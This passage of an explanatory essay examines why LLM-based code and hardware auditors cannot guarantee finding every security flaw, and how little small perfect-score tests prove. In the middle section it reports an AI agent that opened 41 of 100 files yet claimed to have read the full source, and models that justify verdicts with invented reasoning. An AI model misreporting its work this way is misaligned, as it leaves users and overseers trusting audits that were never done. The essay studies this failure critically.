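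With this and one other improvement, they tried to prove that ten open-source designs take the same time whatever the secret is, allowing an hour for each attempt. Eight attempts succeeded, with the best configurations up to 49 times faster than the standard algorithm. The other two, on a floating-point multiplier and a floating-point divider, did not finish within the hour. They produced only bounded proofs, which show that the outputs match for the first 15 cycles of the multiplier and the first 103 of the divider. A bounded proof doesn't cover later cycles, so the multiplier could still contain a Trojan that starts leaking in the sixteenth.

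Size did not predict difficulty well. The doubled multiplier had about 18,000 gates. A doubled processor core with about 124,000 gates and a secure enclave (a protected computing unit) with 1.2 million each took under two seconds in the best configuration.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification*, found one reason why small designs can be hard to verify. Two copies of a register may need to match only during certain phases of a computation and may hold different leftover values the rest of the time, so a proof can't rely on them always matching. Letting the model checker look for facts of the form "these registers match during this phase" reduced the divider's proof time to 34 seconds. The multiplier still exceeded the half-hour limit in every configuration. With one of the two model checkers, the same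 technique slowed verification of the processor core from about 5 seconds to at least two minutes.

It is therefore hard to know in advance whether a proof will finish. In *SLED-IFV*, the plain proofs that finished took between 39 seconds and more than two hours. Two did not finish, and Dai and colleagues completed them by having a language model suggest how to split them. When a proof doesn't finish, a sound auditor has to report the site as unresolved.

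### What the guarantee depends on

Dai and colleagues define a verification task as a design, a protected source, a public observation and a set of assumptions. A proof shows only that the source doesn't influence that observation of the design while the assumptions hold, so a mistake in any of the four can make a report of no violations useless.

The policy specifies the source and the observation. If nobody marks k as secret, every method in the table passes the leaking circuit. A proof about one observation doesn't carry over to another. For the arithmetic circuits in the benchmark, Tan and colleagues choose as the sink the signal that a result is ready, and prove that the operands don't affect *when* the answer appears. The answer itself still depends on the operands, so anyone who can read it learns something about them.

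The assumptions restrict which inputs the proof considers. None of the ten designs in that benchmark takes constant time on all inputs, so the proofs hold only for restricted inputs. For a small processor called Sodor, they cover only programs that use certain instructions and no branches. This restriction is reasonable because cryptographic code can keep to such instructions, but somebody has to make sure that it does. An assumption can also hide a leak. The leaking circuit satisfies noninterference under the assumption that x never equals 0xDEADC0DE, and a model checker will prove it.

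Contradictory assumptions are worse, because if the set-up requires x to be both 0 and 1, no run satisfies it and any claim about all runs is true. Dai and colleagues guard against such mistakes in *SLED-IFV* by also running each set-up on a version of the design with a deliberate leak. If the model checker fails to find that leak, the set-up is faulty. Finding the leak doesn't show that the assumptions match how people will use the chip.

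The proof also relies on a model of how programs run, which leaves out some things real programs can do. Denning and Denning describe a program that passes their basic rules and still leaks. It repeatedly adds a secret number x to a running total, and after each addition writes the number of additions so far to a public file. Eventually the total exceeds the largest number the machine can store, and the program stops with an error. Dividing that largest number by the last count in the file gives an estimate of x. If the limit is about 2.1 billion and the count stopped at 2,147, x is about a million. The rules don't catch this leak because they don't treat the overflow as a branch. Denning and Denning propose switching off all such error handling except where the program states it explicitly, so that the compiler can check it like other code.

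The theorem of Volpano and colleagues has similar limits. It compares only runs that finish, so a program can pass the rules even if it loops forever when the key bit is 1 and sets y to 1 otherwise. Anyone who sees whether the program finishes learns the bit. The theorem also fails if the language has a random number generator whose output may go into a public variable, since two runs from the same memory can then end differently. It fails too if programmers may declare untrusted data trusted, a step that Volpano and colleagues call practically useful. The web page that looks up domain names needs a similar step. After checking that the visitor's text contains no semicolon or other special character, the program has to treat the text as safe, and the guarantee then depends on the check catching all dangerous text.

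Finally, a verification result depends on the method's trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the result to hold. In the set-up of Tan and colleagues, one program builds the doubled circuit, another translates it into elementary gates, and a model checker produces the proof. A bug in any of them could cause a leaking design to be reported as proved. The component that suggests phases in which registers might match does not need to be trusted, because the model checker uses a suggestion only after proving it. An independent program can also recheck a finished invariant, which is far easier than finding one. Even a flawless tool verifies only a description of the chip, and a manufacturing fault can make the chip behave differently.

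### Gaps left on purpose

Some of these limits are deliberate. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015), a manifesto by ten researchers in program analysis, argues that practically everyone who builds a tool for whole programs leaves something out on purpose. The researchers knew of no realistic whole-program analyser, for purposes such as finding bugs, that didn't. (They distinguish these tools from type systems, which can check a program piece by piece.)

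JavaScript's `eval` function, which runs text as code, is a typical omission. If a program calls `eval(msg)` and `msg` arrives over the network, the text might be `leak = secret` or anything else. A sound analyser has to assume that the call can do whatever the language permits, and so would flag a large part of the program. Many analysers therefore treat the call as if it did nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance. Analysers for Java often ignore reflection, which lets a program choose the code it runs by name at run time. Analysers for C often ignore the effects of arithmetic on memory addresses.

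Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it over-approximates most of the language but leaves out a few features that experts know about. Analyses leave these out because handling every feature soundly usually produces so many spurious behaviours that the results are useless, and computing them all makes the tool too slow for large programs. Astrée and Frama-C later met NIST's criteria for soundness on NIST's test cases, but that doesn't establish how they would perform on arbitrary industrial code.

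The manifesto mainly calls on researchers to state what their analyses leave out and to measure how much it matters. Papers often mention such gaps only in passing, it argues, and readers may wrongly conclude that the analysis is sound. A list of exceptions is also of little use if most programs use the excluded features. Very few JavaScript programs above a certain size avoid `eval` entirely, so an analysis that is "sound except for `eval`" doesn't cover most of them. Experts consulted for the manifesto could not name a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use the dangerous features.

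Still, an auditor can deal with a documented gap. If an analyser's documentation lists `eval` as its only omission, a developer can search the code for it. If there are no calls to `eval`, the omission doesn't weaken a clean report for that program. If there are some, someone can examine them by hand or remove them. The earlier auditor that looked for lines with `==` and the name of a key also had a gap, since it missed the same comparison written with `^`. But nobody had documented that gap, so a developer with a clean report would have had no reason to search for `^`.

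## Why does an LLM auditor offer neither guarantee?

A type checker's algorithm requires it to examine every assignment in a program. In an LLM audit, a language model decides at many points what to read and what to conclude from it. A violation appears in the final report only if none of these decisions excludes it, and nothing in the process guarantees this.

*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor in which an ordinary program directs the audit and sends a model narrow questions about one function at a time. With a general coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, a user requests an audit of a repository, and the model, which can run commands, decides how to carry it out.

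RepoAudit looks for three kinds of memory bug, of which the null pointer dereference is the easiest to follow. A program sets a pointer to null, meaning that it points at nothing, and later tries to use whatever it points at, which usually causes a crash. The search for this bug works like a search for flow violations, although a null is neither secret nor untrusted. The source is where the null enters, and the sink is where the program uses the pointer.

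### Where a violation can drop out

An auditor has to open every file that contains part of a violation. RepoAudit's program searches the whole repository for sources, but the model reads only the functions that a source seems to reach. A coding agent chooses which files to read. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses* (Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues, 2026) found that agents read a median of 12 to 17 files regardless of project size, which was 54% of the files in small projects and 0.2% in the largest.

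Agents can leave files unread even when all the files would fit in the model's context window. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files that fit within each commercial model's context window. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files, missed all four planted flaws, and reported that it had read the full source. All 100 files would have filled less than 4% of its context window. The agent's software accepts a final report whether or not the agent has opened every file. The test instructions in *Antares* (2026) limit the agent to 15 terminal commands before it names the vulnerable files or declares that it found none.

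The auditor also needs to recognise every source and sink. RepoAudit finds sources with short, hand-written patterns. For null pointers, it starts from literal nulls in the code and from some of the project's own functions, but not from `malloc`, the standard C function for requesting memory, which returns null when it fails. Meta's static analyser Infer allows for that failure and reported five bugs in one project on that basis. Guo and colleagues count the five as true bugs but object that the assumption behind them doesn't always hold.

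A coding agent usually has no such patterns. An audit prompt in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tells the model to identify "untrusted or externally controlled values" and leaves it to work out which values those are. Text that a visitor submits through a web form is an obvious candidate, but it is less obvious once one page has stored the text in a database and another page reads it back later.

The auditor has to follow the data from each source. RepoAudit gives the model the function that contains the source and prompts it to list where the value can go along each path through the function. If the model lists a return to the caller, RepoAudit looks up the function's callers and repeats the prompt for them. In one real project, the function `field2json` sets a pointer to null and, under one condition, returns it unchanged. Its caller, `parse_msg`, then uses the pointer without checking it. RepoAudit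 found this bug because the model listed the return among the places the null could go. If the model had left it out, that search would have ended before reaching `parse_msg`.

To catch every violation, RepoAudit needs the model's list of flows to be complete for every function. A parser checks whether the listed flows are in a possible order, but no part of RepoAudit looks for flows that the model omitted. In the libsass project, one function allocates an object and passes it to another function, which requests more memory. If that request fails, the second function returns early and nothing frees the object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the main experiments, overlooked the early return, so RepoAudit missed the leak. RepoAudit found it when run with DeepSeek R1 instead.

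The wording of the prompt also affects which bugs the model finds. When Guo and colleagues removed a hint to pick out the relevant statements first, the number of true bugs it found fell from 40 to 21.

A sound analyser flags any flow it can't rule out, but RepoAudit treats a flow the model doesn't mention as nonexistent. It also stops tracing a value after four functions, even if the value travels further, and Guo and colleagues state that their tool is "not sound" for this reason. A coding agent typically leaves the stopping point to the model.

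Next, the auditor has to determine whether the program can take the path it has found. RepoAudit prompts the model to check whether the conditions along the path contradict each other, and discards the finding if the answer is yes. The conditions are contradictory in the earlier circuit that selects the key only if x equals both 1 and 2, but not in the one triggered by 0xDEADC0DE, however unlikely that value is. If the model reports a contradiction where there is none, a real violation is discarded. A correct solver rules out a path only when no values satisfy its conditions, whereas RepoAudit acts on the model's yes or no without checking the explanation that comes with it.

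In tests on 15 projects, removing RepoAudit's checks on flows and paths raised false alarms from 11 to 38, while the number of true bugs stayed at 40. The checks therefore seem to have filtered out no true bugs there, but the result covers only 40 bugs. A coding agent filters its findings when it writes the report, and it can omit a flaw whose code it has read. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested failed to report a planted flaw about one time in six even when they had read all the lines needed to spot it.

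The losses accumulate because each stage works only with what the previous one passed on. If five stages each kept 95% of the violations that reached them, the report would contain 77% of the total.

### Where false alarms enter

The same judgements also cause false alarms. A model may report a flow that doesn't exist, overlook a check that makes a flow harmless, or lack a fact that isn't in the code it is given. In one of RepoAudit's false alarms, a function could return null only if the name it received was missing. Its caller took the name from configuration data, which the software had already checked against rules that required a name. The name could therefore never be missing, but the model lacked that information.

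A type checker raises a false alarm on `k[0] ^ k[0]` because of a rule that also catches real leaks. An LLM auditor's false alarms come with no such protection against missed bugs. In libsass, RepoAudit raised one false alarm and still missed the leak described above.

### Guarantee and track record

People often confuse three claims about an auditor. The claim that it is sound covers every program and has to be justified by how the auditor works. The claim that it has never missed a violation covers only past tests. The claim that it is usually right describes a rate, which allows for some errors.

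RepoAudit found all 21 bugs that earlier research had reported in the 15 projects, and 40 of its 51 reports were correct. But it found 46 bugs in the same projects when DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, so it had missed at least six with the original model.

Guo and colleagues obtained the main results with the model's temperature set to zero. A language model produces text piece by piece, and the temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each piece. At zero, the model always takes the likeliest piece, so in principle it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same code. (In practice, some variation between runs can remain.)

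Running a model deterministically makes the auditor a fixed function from programs to reports, but that function can still be wrong. The earlier auditor that searched for `==` was repeatable, and it missed the version of the leak written with `^` every time. Whether an auditor ever misses a violation depends on its reports for all programs, and rerunning it on the same few adds no information about the others. If a deterministic auditor always finishes, it must be wrong about at least one program, the earlier program Q built around a copy of it.

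### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A good track record would be stronger evidence about new programs if the auditor had been right for reasons that also apply to them. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) examined those reasons. The study began with 64 pairs of C/C++ functions, each pairing a function that uses memory after freeing it with its repaired version. Four models judged the functions and explained their verdicts in ordinary prose, and two security experts checked the explanations.

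The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, while random guessing would average 50%. Between 19% and 34% of the answers relied on claims that nobody could check against the code supplied. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged one function safe by appealing to an "accepted kernel convention". It also cited outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

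For the main study, Hu and colleagues built a tool called VERA. It makes a model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists the relevant variables and operations, traces what happens to each piece of memory along each path, says which rules the code breaks, and gives a verdict. VERA then checks the record against the code and against itself, mostly with ordinary programs. Hu and colleagues ran it on the answers of six models to 851 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, covering five classes of memory and resource flaws. The share of records with each kind of error was almost the same whether the verdict was right or wrong:

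| Error in the record | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing or invented | 51% | 48% |
| Reference to a path that the record never declared | 23% | 22% |
| A listed operation missing from the trace | 31% | 31% |
| A change of state that the code doesn't support | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict or rule findings that conflict with the trace | 64% | 59% |

Some of these errors may be mistakes in filling in the form, since a model could consider a step without recording it. The errors in the last row are harder to explain that way. In one record, Claude Sonnet 5 noted that a pointer was null, used the pointer in the next step, and then recorded that the code breaks no rule about null pointers. The six models don't include the strongest ones now available, which may make fewer errors.

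The equal rates also limit VERA's use as a filter for unreliable reports, which Hu and colleagues suggest to analysts. If right and wrong verdicts fail a check equally often, discarding those that fail leaves the proportion of right verdicts unchanged.

One of their examples shows why a correct verdict on one program may be little evidence of how the model will do on the next. A function calls `cache_remove`, and an outdated comment beside the call describes it as removing an entry. The call only takes the entry out of an index. A few lines later, the function frees the entry and then uses the entry's name in a log message. The model correctly reported a use of freed memory, but it relied on the comment and so placed the flaw at a harmless line between the call and the real free.

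Suppose a developer moves the log message above the line that frees the entry. The flaw is gone but the comment remains, so the same reasoning produces a false alarm. If the developer instead deletes the comment and leaves the flaw, the auditor may miss it because its reasoning relied on the comment. The original verdict was therefore evidence only about programs where a misleading comment happens to accompany the flaw. By contrast, a type checker rejects the leaking circuit because a secret reaches a public variable, and that reason applies to any program where this happens.

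The paired functions suggest that this is common. In 32.3% of 777 pairs, the records for the vulnerable function and its repaired version contained exactly the same errors. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models judged, every model flagged the same 103 safe functions and passed the same 37 vulnerable ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models often respond to code that looks dangerous and then construct a trace to justify the verdict.

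### Human auditors and imperfect analysers

Human auditors don't offer a guarantee either. Nobody can prove that a person's reading of a function was complete, and Kawakoya and colleagues point out that human reviewers have limited reading budgets, just as LLM agents do. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many bugs people leave in code. It had coding agents audit 20 repositories as they stood in January 2025, and compared the findings with the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The agents found only a small share of those bugs. But a panel of models, whose verdicts mostly agreed with a human grader's, judged 84% of the agents' other findings to be real bugs, which the maintainers had either not noticed or not yet fixed. A clean report from a person therefore doesn't prove that the code is free of bugs, and an organisation choosing between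 a person and a model has to compare how much each misses and what each costs.

Practical analysers have gaps too, as *In Defense of Soundiness* argues. But those gaps come from rules that someone wrote, so the developers can list them and test how much they matter. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* did this for Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform. The researchers documented Clousot's deliberate unsafe assumptions and added code to six open-source projects to detect when these failed at run time. Clousot analysed 33% of the methods (functions) soundly. In the rest it made unsafe assumptions, which failed in 2% to 26% of the methods. The researchers inspected those methods by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed as a result.

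RepoAudit has some gaps of this kind, such as its four-function limit. A developer who knows about the limit can look for longer call chains and examine them separately. But the developer can't search the code for functions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet will overlook an early return. The only way to find them is to run the model on each function and compare its answer with the right one, which the audit was supposed to provide.

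Researchers can find patterns in a model's errors. Hu and colleagues found that functions whose records left out steps had 1.66 times as many loops as functions without errors. This helps a reviewer decide which functions to check again, but the model can still fail on a function with no loops. A particular miss can also be hard to reproduce. Smyth and colleagues note that the commercial agents they tested offer no way to keep the random choices the same between runs, so nobody can repeat a run exactly.

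### Flaws without a rule

Models can also find flaws that a rule-based analyser has no rule to detect. In one review that Smyth and colleagues set up, a payments service accepts a batch of accounting entries, checks the caller's permission for only the first account, and then posts every entry. Claude Fable 5 reported this flaw and three other planted ones in a run where it read all 221 files. A type checker would catch the permission flaw only if someone had written down that the caller needs permission for every account. A model can infer that rule from the code's evident purpose. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* observes that fixed logical rules can't easily capture certain vulnerabilities, and *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) bases an audit on inferring unstated assumptions.

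RepoAudit also has practical advantages. Unlike Infer, which analysed only eight of the 15 projects, it doesn't need to compile the code. In a further set of nine projects, RepoAudit found 185 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed or fixed 174.

Inferring a programmer's intent from names and comments is risky because they can be wrong, as when the model trusted the outdated comment. But there is no sound alternative for a flaw like the one in the payments service, because no analysis can guarantee that it will catch every breach of a rule that nobody has stated.

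## What does a perfect score on a few known vulnerabilities show?

An LLM auditor's design doesn't guarantee that it finds every violation, so the case for trusting it usually rests on test scores. *LLM-IFT* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to look for flow violations in hardware. With two of the four models tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, the system had a 100% success rate and no false alarms. Those models are now several generations old, but the problem of interpreting a perfect score is the same for newer ones. The result seems to rest on about eight leaking designs, and an auditor that misses one leak in ten would find all eight 43% of the time.

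### How LLM-IFT works

IFT stands for information-flow tracking. The taint bits described earlier are a form of IFT that follows fixed formulas, whereas LLM-IFT uses a language model to infer from the code where the data goes. The code is at the register-transfer level (RTL), where engineers usually write a digital circuit before software translates it into gates.

The first two of its four steps use ordinary programs. One parses the code and extracts the design's modules, the named blocks that make up a circuit. Another builds a graph of their dependencies and sorts the modules so that each comes after those it depends on.

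In the third step, the model goes through the modules in that order. Each prompt contains a module's code, its neighbours in the graph, and definitions of two established methods for tracking data, one through gates and the other through wires. The model lists the sensitive data in the module, the outputs this data affects, what the logic does to it and where it goes next. LLM-IFT adds the answer to a running record, which it includes in the prompts for later modules. In the fourth step, the model checks the whole record for a complete path from a secret to an output. If it finds one, it lists the path and explains the leak.

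One of the leaks that LLM-IFT traced is in a circuit for AES, a standard cipher. A Trojan in the circuit XORs bits of the key with a pseudorandom sequence and drives eight wires at once with each resulting bit, which produces a signal strong enough for an attacker to measure from outside. The plaintext seeds the sequence, and an attacker who can regenerate the sequence can XOR it with the measured signal to recover the key bits.

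Another example comes from OpenTitan and happens to use the same trigger value as the circuit in the earlier sections. A transmitter compares a sensitive stored value with 0xDEADC0DE and, if they match, sends the stored value's lowest bit. LLM-IFT reports this path as a leak, but it may not violate noninterference. The lowest bit of 0xDEADC0DE is 0, so the transmitter always sends 0 when the values match. An observer learns nothing if it also sends 0 when they differ, but learns whether they match if it sends something else. Mashnoor and colleagues don't say what the transmitter sends when the values differ.

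The model's judgement determines the results of the last two steps. If the model omits a flow from its answer for one module, the later prompts contain an incomplete record, much as in RepoAudit. Dai and colleagues point out that LLM-IFT has no formal proof tool to check its predictions.

### What the 100% covers

Most of the test designs come from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with Trojans. Of the 212 Trojan designs that Mashnoor and colleagues considered, 14 leak information. They list these 14, another 14 designs without leaks, and five OpenTitan modules, three of which have planted leaks. But a note under the table of results gives a smaller number. It puts the false-alarm rates down to 16 designs, eight with leaks and eight without. The table compares LLM-IFT with a version that doesn't break the design into modules:

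| Model | Success, whole design | False alarms, whole design | Success, by module | False alarms, by module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.29% | 71.4% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.5% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen Plus | 68.75% | 62.5% | 81.25% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50% | 100% | 81.25% | 37.5% |

The table has no column for missed leaks, but we can infer them. A score of 81.25% is 13 out of 16, which suggests that "success" is the pass rate over leaking and clean designs together. Qwen Plus, working by module, would then have made three errors. Its 25% false-alarm rate on eight clean designs accounts for two, so the third must be a missed leak. Llama 3.3 would also have made three errors, but all three were false alarms, with no missed leaks.

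The same arithmetic gives a surprising result for the version without modules: no model missed a leak. DeepSeek V3 made six errors, Qwen Plus five and Llama 3.3 eight, and all of them were false alarms. Llama 3.3 simply flagged all 16 designs. (GPT-4o's percentages in that version don't fit 16 designs. They fit 14 or 28, split equally, and again every error is a false alarm.)

If this inference is right, splitting the design into modules raised the scores only by reducing false alarms, and the one missed leak in the table occurred with the split. But Mashnoor and colleagues mention misses when a leak ran through several modules, and describe the models as less sensitive to hidden leaks without the split. They may have seen this in runs that aren't in the table.

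The clean designs also make the perfect score look like stronger evidence than it is. An auditor can miss a leak only in a design that has one, so the 16 correct verdicts on this set include only eight chances to miss. For GPT-4o, the number could be seven, eight or 14, depending on which designs it received.

### How high could the miss rate still be?

Suppose an auditor misses each leak with probability m, independently of the others. It then finds all n leaks in a test with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. If m is 50%, it will find all eight leaks only 0.4% of the time, so the perfect score is good evidence against a miss rate that high. The score is much weaker evidence against a miss rate of 10%, because an auditor with that rate would find all eight about 43% of the time.

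By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The highest miss rate that the test doesn't rule out is the one that gives a perfect score exactly 5% of the time:

**(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).**

For eight leaks, m is 31%. Saying with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 31% means that an auditor with a higher miss rate would find all eight less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 31% is likely. The true rate could be 2%, and a perfect score on eight leaks isn't enough to distinguish the two.

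There is a simpler version for larger tests. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3, and for small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m. The limit is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude that there was no risk. They give it for series of more than 30. The rule is too pessimistic for smaller ones:

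| Leaks in the test, all found | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the OpenTitan modules) | 63% | 100% |
| 8 (LLM-IFT's table of results) | 31% | 38% |
| 14 (all the leaking Trust-Hub designs) | 19% | 21% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

An auditor would have to find all of 299 known leaks to show that it misses at most 1% of leaks. Even if LLM-IFT found all 17 leaks on the longer list (14 from Trust-Hub and three from OpenTitan), the upper limit on its miss rate would still be 16%.

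Engineers who need very low failure rates have had to run thousands of tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence took 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. The requirement was relatively modest because the reactor had a second, simpler shutdown system.

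### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation treats the eight leaks as a random sample of those that the auditor will encounter in use. In the reactor test, a simulator produced demands that were statistically representative of real ones, and the parties agreed on this in advance. It is harder to establish whether known vulnerabilities resemble unknown ones, and a larger test doesn't establish it.

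The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses tests in which several questions concern the same passage of text, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Some of the LLM-IFT designs are related in a similar way, because their Trojans all leak the secret by spreading it over many clock cycles. In an extreme case, if the eight leaks were variations on two patterns and a model that recognised a pattern found every leak of that kind, the test would contain only two independent cases. The upper limit on the miss rate would then be 78%.

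Even with independent cases, the usual error bars are misleading when the score is perfect. The textbook formula for the 95% margin on a success rate p, measured on n cases, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 100%, the margin is zero, whether n is eight or 8,000. Bowyer and colleagues show that this happens in real tests of language models. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly draws samples from the observed results, has the same problem, because any sample drawn from eight successes contains only successes.

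Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian calculation. For a score of eight out of eight, the Wilson interval includes miss rates up to 32%, almost the same as the exact bound. In the small-sample comparisons in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval contained the true value 95.3% of the time and the bootstrap interval 82.5%. With only 15 cases, the bootstrap figure fell to 69.4%.

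A perfect score is also weaker evidence if developers keep changing the auditor until it passes. Littlewood and Wright warn that if a regulator lets a company repeat the same test on reactor software after every failure, any software will pass eventually, however unreliable it is. Retesting an LLM auditor is easy, since a developer only has to reword the prompt. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all have a true miss rate of 31%, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one of them finds all eight leaks is 64%. If the developer publishes only that version's score, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. Testing the chosen version on new leaks would avoid the problem.

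### Similar claims in 2026

Small tests with perfect scores continue to appear. *SecureRAG-RTL* (Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14 hardware designs, each with a known flaw. Its method searches 50 hardware weaknesses from MITRE's catalogue for those that best match a summary of the design, then prompts a model to check for each of the top matches. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 14 flaws, up from eight and seven without it, and GPT-5 found 12.

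A model that finds 14 out of 14 flaws could still have a miss rate of 19%, and the rate could be higher here because these were the best two of 18 models. The score also depends on what counts as finding a flaw. Hasan and colleagues separately measured how closely the code that each model pointed to matched the flawed code. For one of the 14 flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4% on this measure. The model may have quoted far too much code, or it may have quoted the wrong code and got credit for a flaw it hadn't located.

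An imperfect score on a large test can be better evidence than a perfect score on a small one. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes a Trojan detector built on a dataset of more than 17,000 designs. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) gives the detector's F1 score for whole modules as 99%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an F1 of 99% requires recall of at least 98%. Even if only a tenth of the designs were used as test cases, luck would have little effect on that number. For Trojans like those in the dataset, this score supports a lower miss rate than a perfect score on eight leaks does.

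Tests on real bugs give much lower scores. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) built an LLM auditor for roots of trust, the components that check a computer's software before it starts. They tested it on 34 known security bugs in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Developers fixed all 34 after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the fixes. The auditor found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. Finding 17 of 34 gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 34% to 66% for the miss rate.

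The same auditor also achieved 100% precision when MacDonald and colleagues ran it three times with Gemini 3.8 Flash on one part of Caliptra's firmware. It reported 24 findings, and all were real by the maintainers' final labels. Yet the same tool and model missed 24 of the 34 known bugs. The two results are connected, because the reviewing agents, which remove false alarms, also wrongly dismissed eight of the 18 known bugs that the agents reading the source files had spotted.

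### From a miss rate to the chance of a leak

The miss rate is the chance of a clean report when there is a leak. Someone who has received a clean report wants to know the chance that there is a leak anyway, which also depends on how common leaks are.

If 100 of 200 designs have one leak each and the other 100 have none, an auditor with a 31% miss rate and no false alarms would return clean reports on 31 of the leaking designs and all 100 of the others. Of these 131 clean reports, 31 are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance that a design leaks from 50% to 24%. That is useful, but it falls far short of showing that the design has no leak.

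In general, let q be the chance of a leak before the audit and f the share of clean designs that the auditor wrongly flags. Bayes' rule gives

**chance of a leak after a clean report = qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)).**

(The zero for f is also a result from only eight designs. If f were 31% too, the answer would rise from 24% to 31%, because fewer of the clean designs would get a clean report.)

The 24% is pessimistic because it uses the highest miss rate that the test doesn't rule out. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further calculations, for the sake of caution, can backfire. Medicine has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use the rule of three to estimate the rate of a drug side effect that nobody saw in the trials, which can make the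 side effect look more common than it is.

The alternative is to average over all possible miss rates. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible before the test, then after eight detections and no misses the average miss rate is 1 in 10, and the chance of a leak after a clean report is 9%. But "equally plausible" is an assumption. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, point out that there is no unique way to express ignorance about a failure rate. One could just as well assume that a rate between 1% and 10% is as likely as one between 10% and 100%, which would give a different average. With only eight cases, the answer depends heavily on such choices.

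It depends even more on q:

| Chance of a leak before the audit | After a clean report, 1% miss rate | 10% miss rate | 31% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 24% |
| 90% | 8% | 47% | 74% |

A buyer who looks only at the auditor's score ignores this. For a small circuit by a careful team, a clean report from a mediocre auditor may be enough. For a large program, q may be close to 100%. Bertolino and Strigini apply the same rule to programs that pass their tests. They consider it implausible in many fields that a program has no defects, except perhaps for simple software written to very strict standards. If q is exactly 100%, a clean report cannot lower it.

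The table assumes that a leaking design has only one leak. If a design has five, and the auditor has an independent 31% chance of missing each one, it will miss all five only 0.3% of the time. A clean report is therefore good evidence that a design does not have many leaks, even if the auditor often misses individual ones. It is much weaker evidence against a single leak, which may be all an attacker needs.

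### Finding most violations and finding all of them

Fixing everything an auditor reports leaves a program clean only if the auditor found every violation. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* announced an LLM agent (called Codex Security since March 2026) that reads a project's code, looks for vulnerabilities and tries to trigger each one in an isolated environment. In tests on what OpenAI calls "golden" repositories, Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities.

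Suppose a program has 50 violations and Aardvark has a 92% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average it misses four. The chance that it finds all 50 is 0.92⁵⁰, or 1.5%. To have a 95% chance of finding all 50, an auditor would need a miss rate of about 0.1% per violation. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is that low, it would have to find every vulnerability in a test of about 2,900.

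The result depends heavily on whether misses are independent. If Aardvark found either everything in a program or nothing, and found everything 92% of the time, it would find all 50 violations 92% of the time. Real misses probably fall between independence and this all-or-nothing pattern, since some programs are harder to audit than others, but we can't tell where from a single average rate.

OpenAI also doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities in the test. Aardvark's 92% could be 23 out of 25, which gives a Wilson interval of 2% to 25% for its miss rate, or 230 out of 250, which gives 5% to 12%.

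An auditor that finds 92% of leaks will find all of them about half the time in a test of eight, and about 31% of the time in a test of 14. LLM-IFT's 100% is therefore compatible with a true detection rate below Aardvark's 92%. The tests used different kinds of cases, so the two scores are weak evidence of which auditor is better.

### What the score does support

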